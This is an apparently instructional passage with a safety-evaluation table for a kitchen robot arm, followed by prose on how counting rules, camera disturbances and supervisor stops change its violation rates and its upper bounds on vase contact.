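| Use | One arm, one kitchen, adults only |
| Hazards | Scratched counter, broken vase; no tests of contact with people |
| Limits and their sources | Pressing force of at most 40 N, from a scratch test on the same counter; no contact with the vase, from the owner |
| Counting rule | At most one violation of each limit per rollout |
| Exposure | 300 rollouts over 5 hours; vase within reach in 120 |
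| Outcomes | 240 safe successes, 27 unsafe successes, 24 safe failures, 9 unsafe failures |
| Violations | Force limit in 36 rollouts, with a peak of 71 N; no contact with the vase |
| Interventions | A supervisor stopped the arm 4 times as it approached the vase; the report counts these as safe failures |
| Disturbances | Camera moved by up to 3 cm in 100 rollouts, which include 24 of the 36 violations |
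| Training seeds | Two more policies, trained in the same way, broke a limit in 9 and 17 per cent of rollouts |

Without the other rows, a reader would learn only that the policy succeeded in 89 per cent of rollouts, broke a limit in 12 per cent and never touched the vase. The row on disturbances shows that the policy broke a limit in 24 per cent of rollouts with the camera moved and 6 per cent of the others, so the overall 12 per cent depends on how often the tester moved the camera.

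The result for the vase depends even more on which rollouts are counted and how the supervisor's stops are treated. With no contact in 300 rollouts, the upper bound on the contact rate is 1.0 per cent. But the robot could reach the vase in only 120 of them, and for an owner who always keeps a vase within reach, only those rollouts are relevant and the bound is 2.5 per cent. If the arm would have hit the vase each time the supervisor stopped it, there would have been 4 contacts in those 120 rollouts, and the bound would be about 7.5 per cent.
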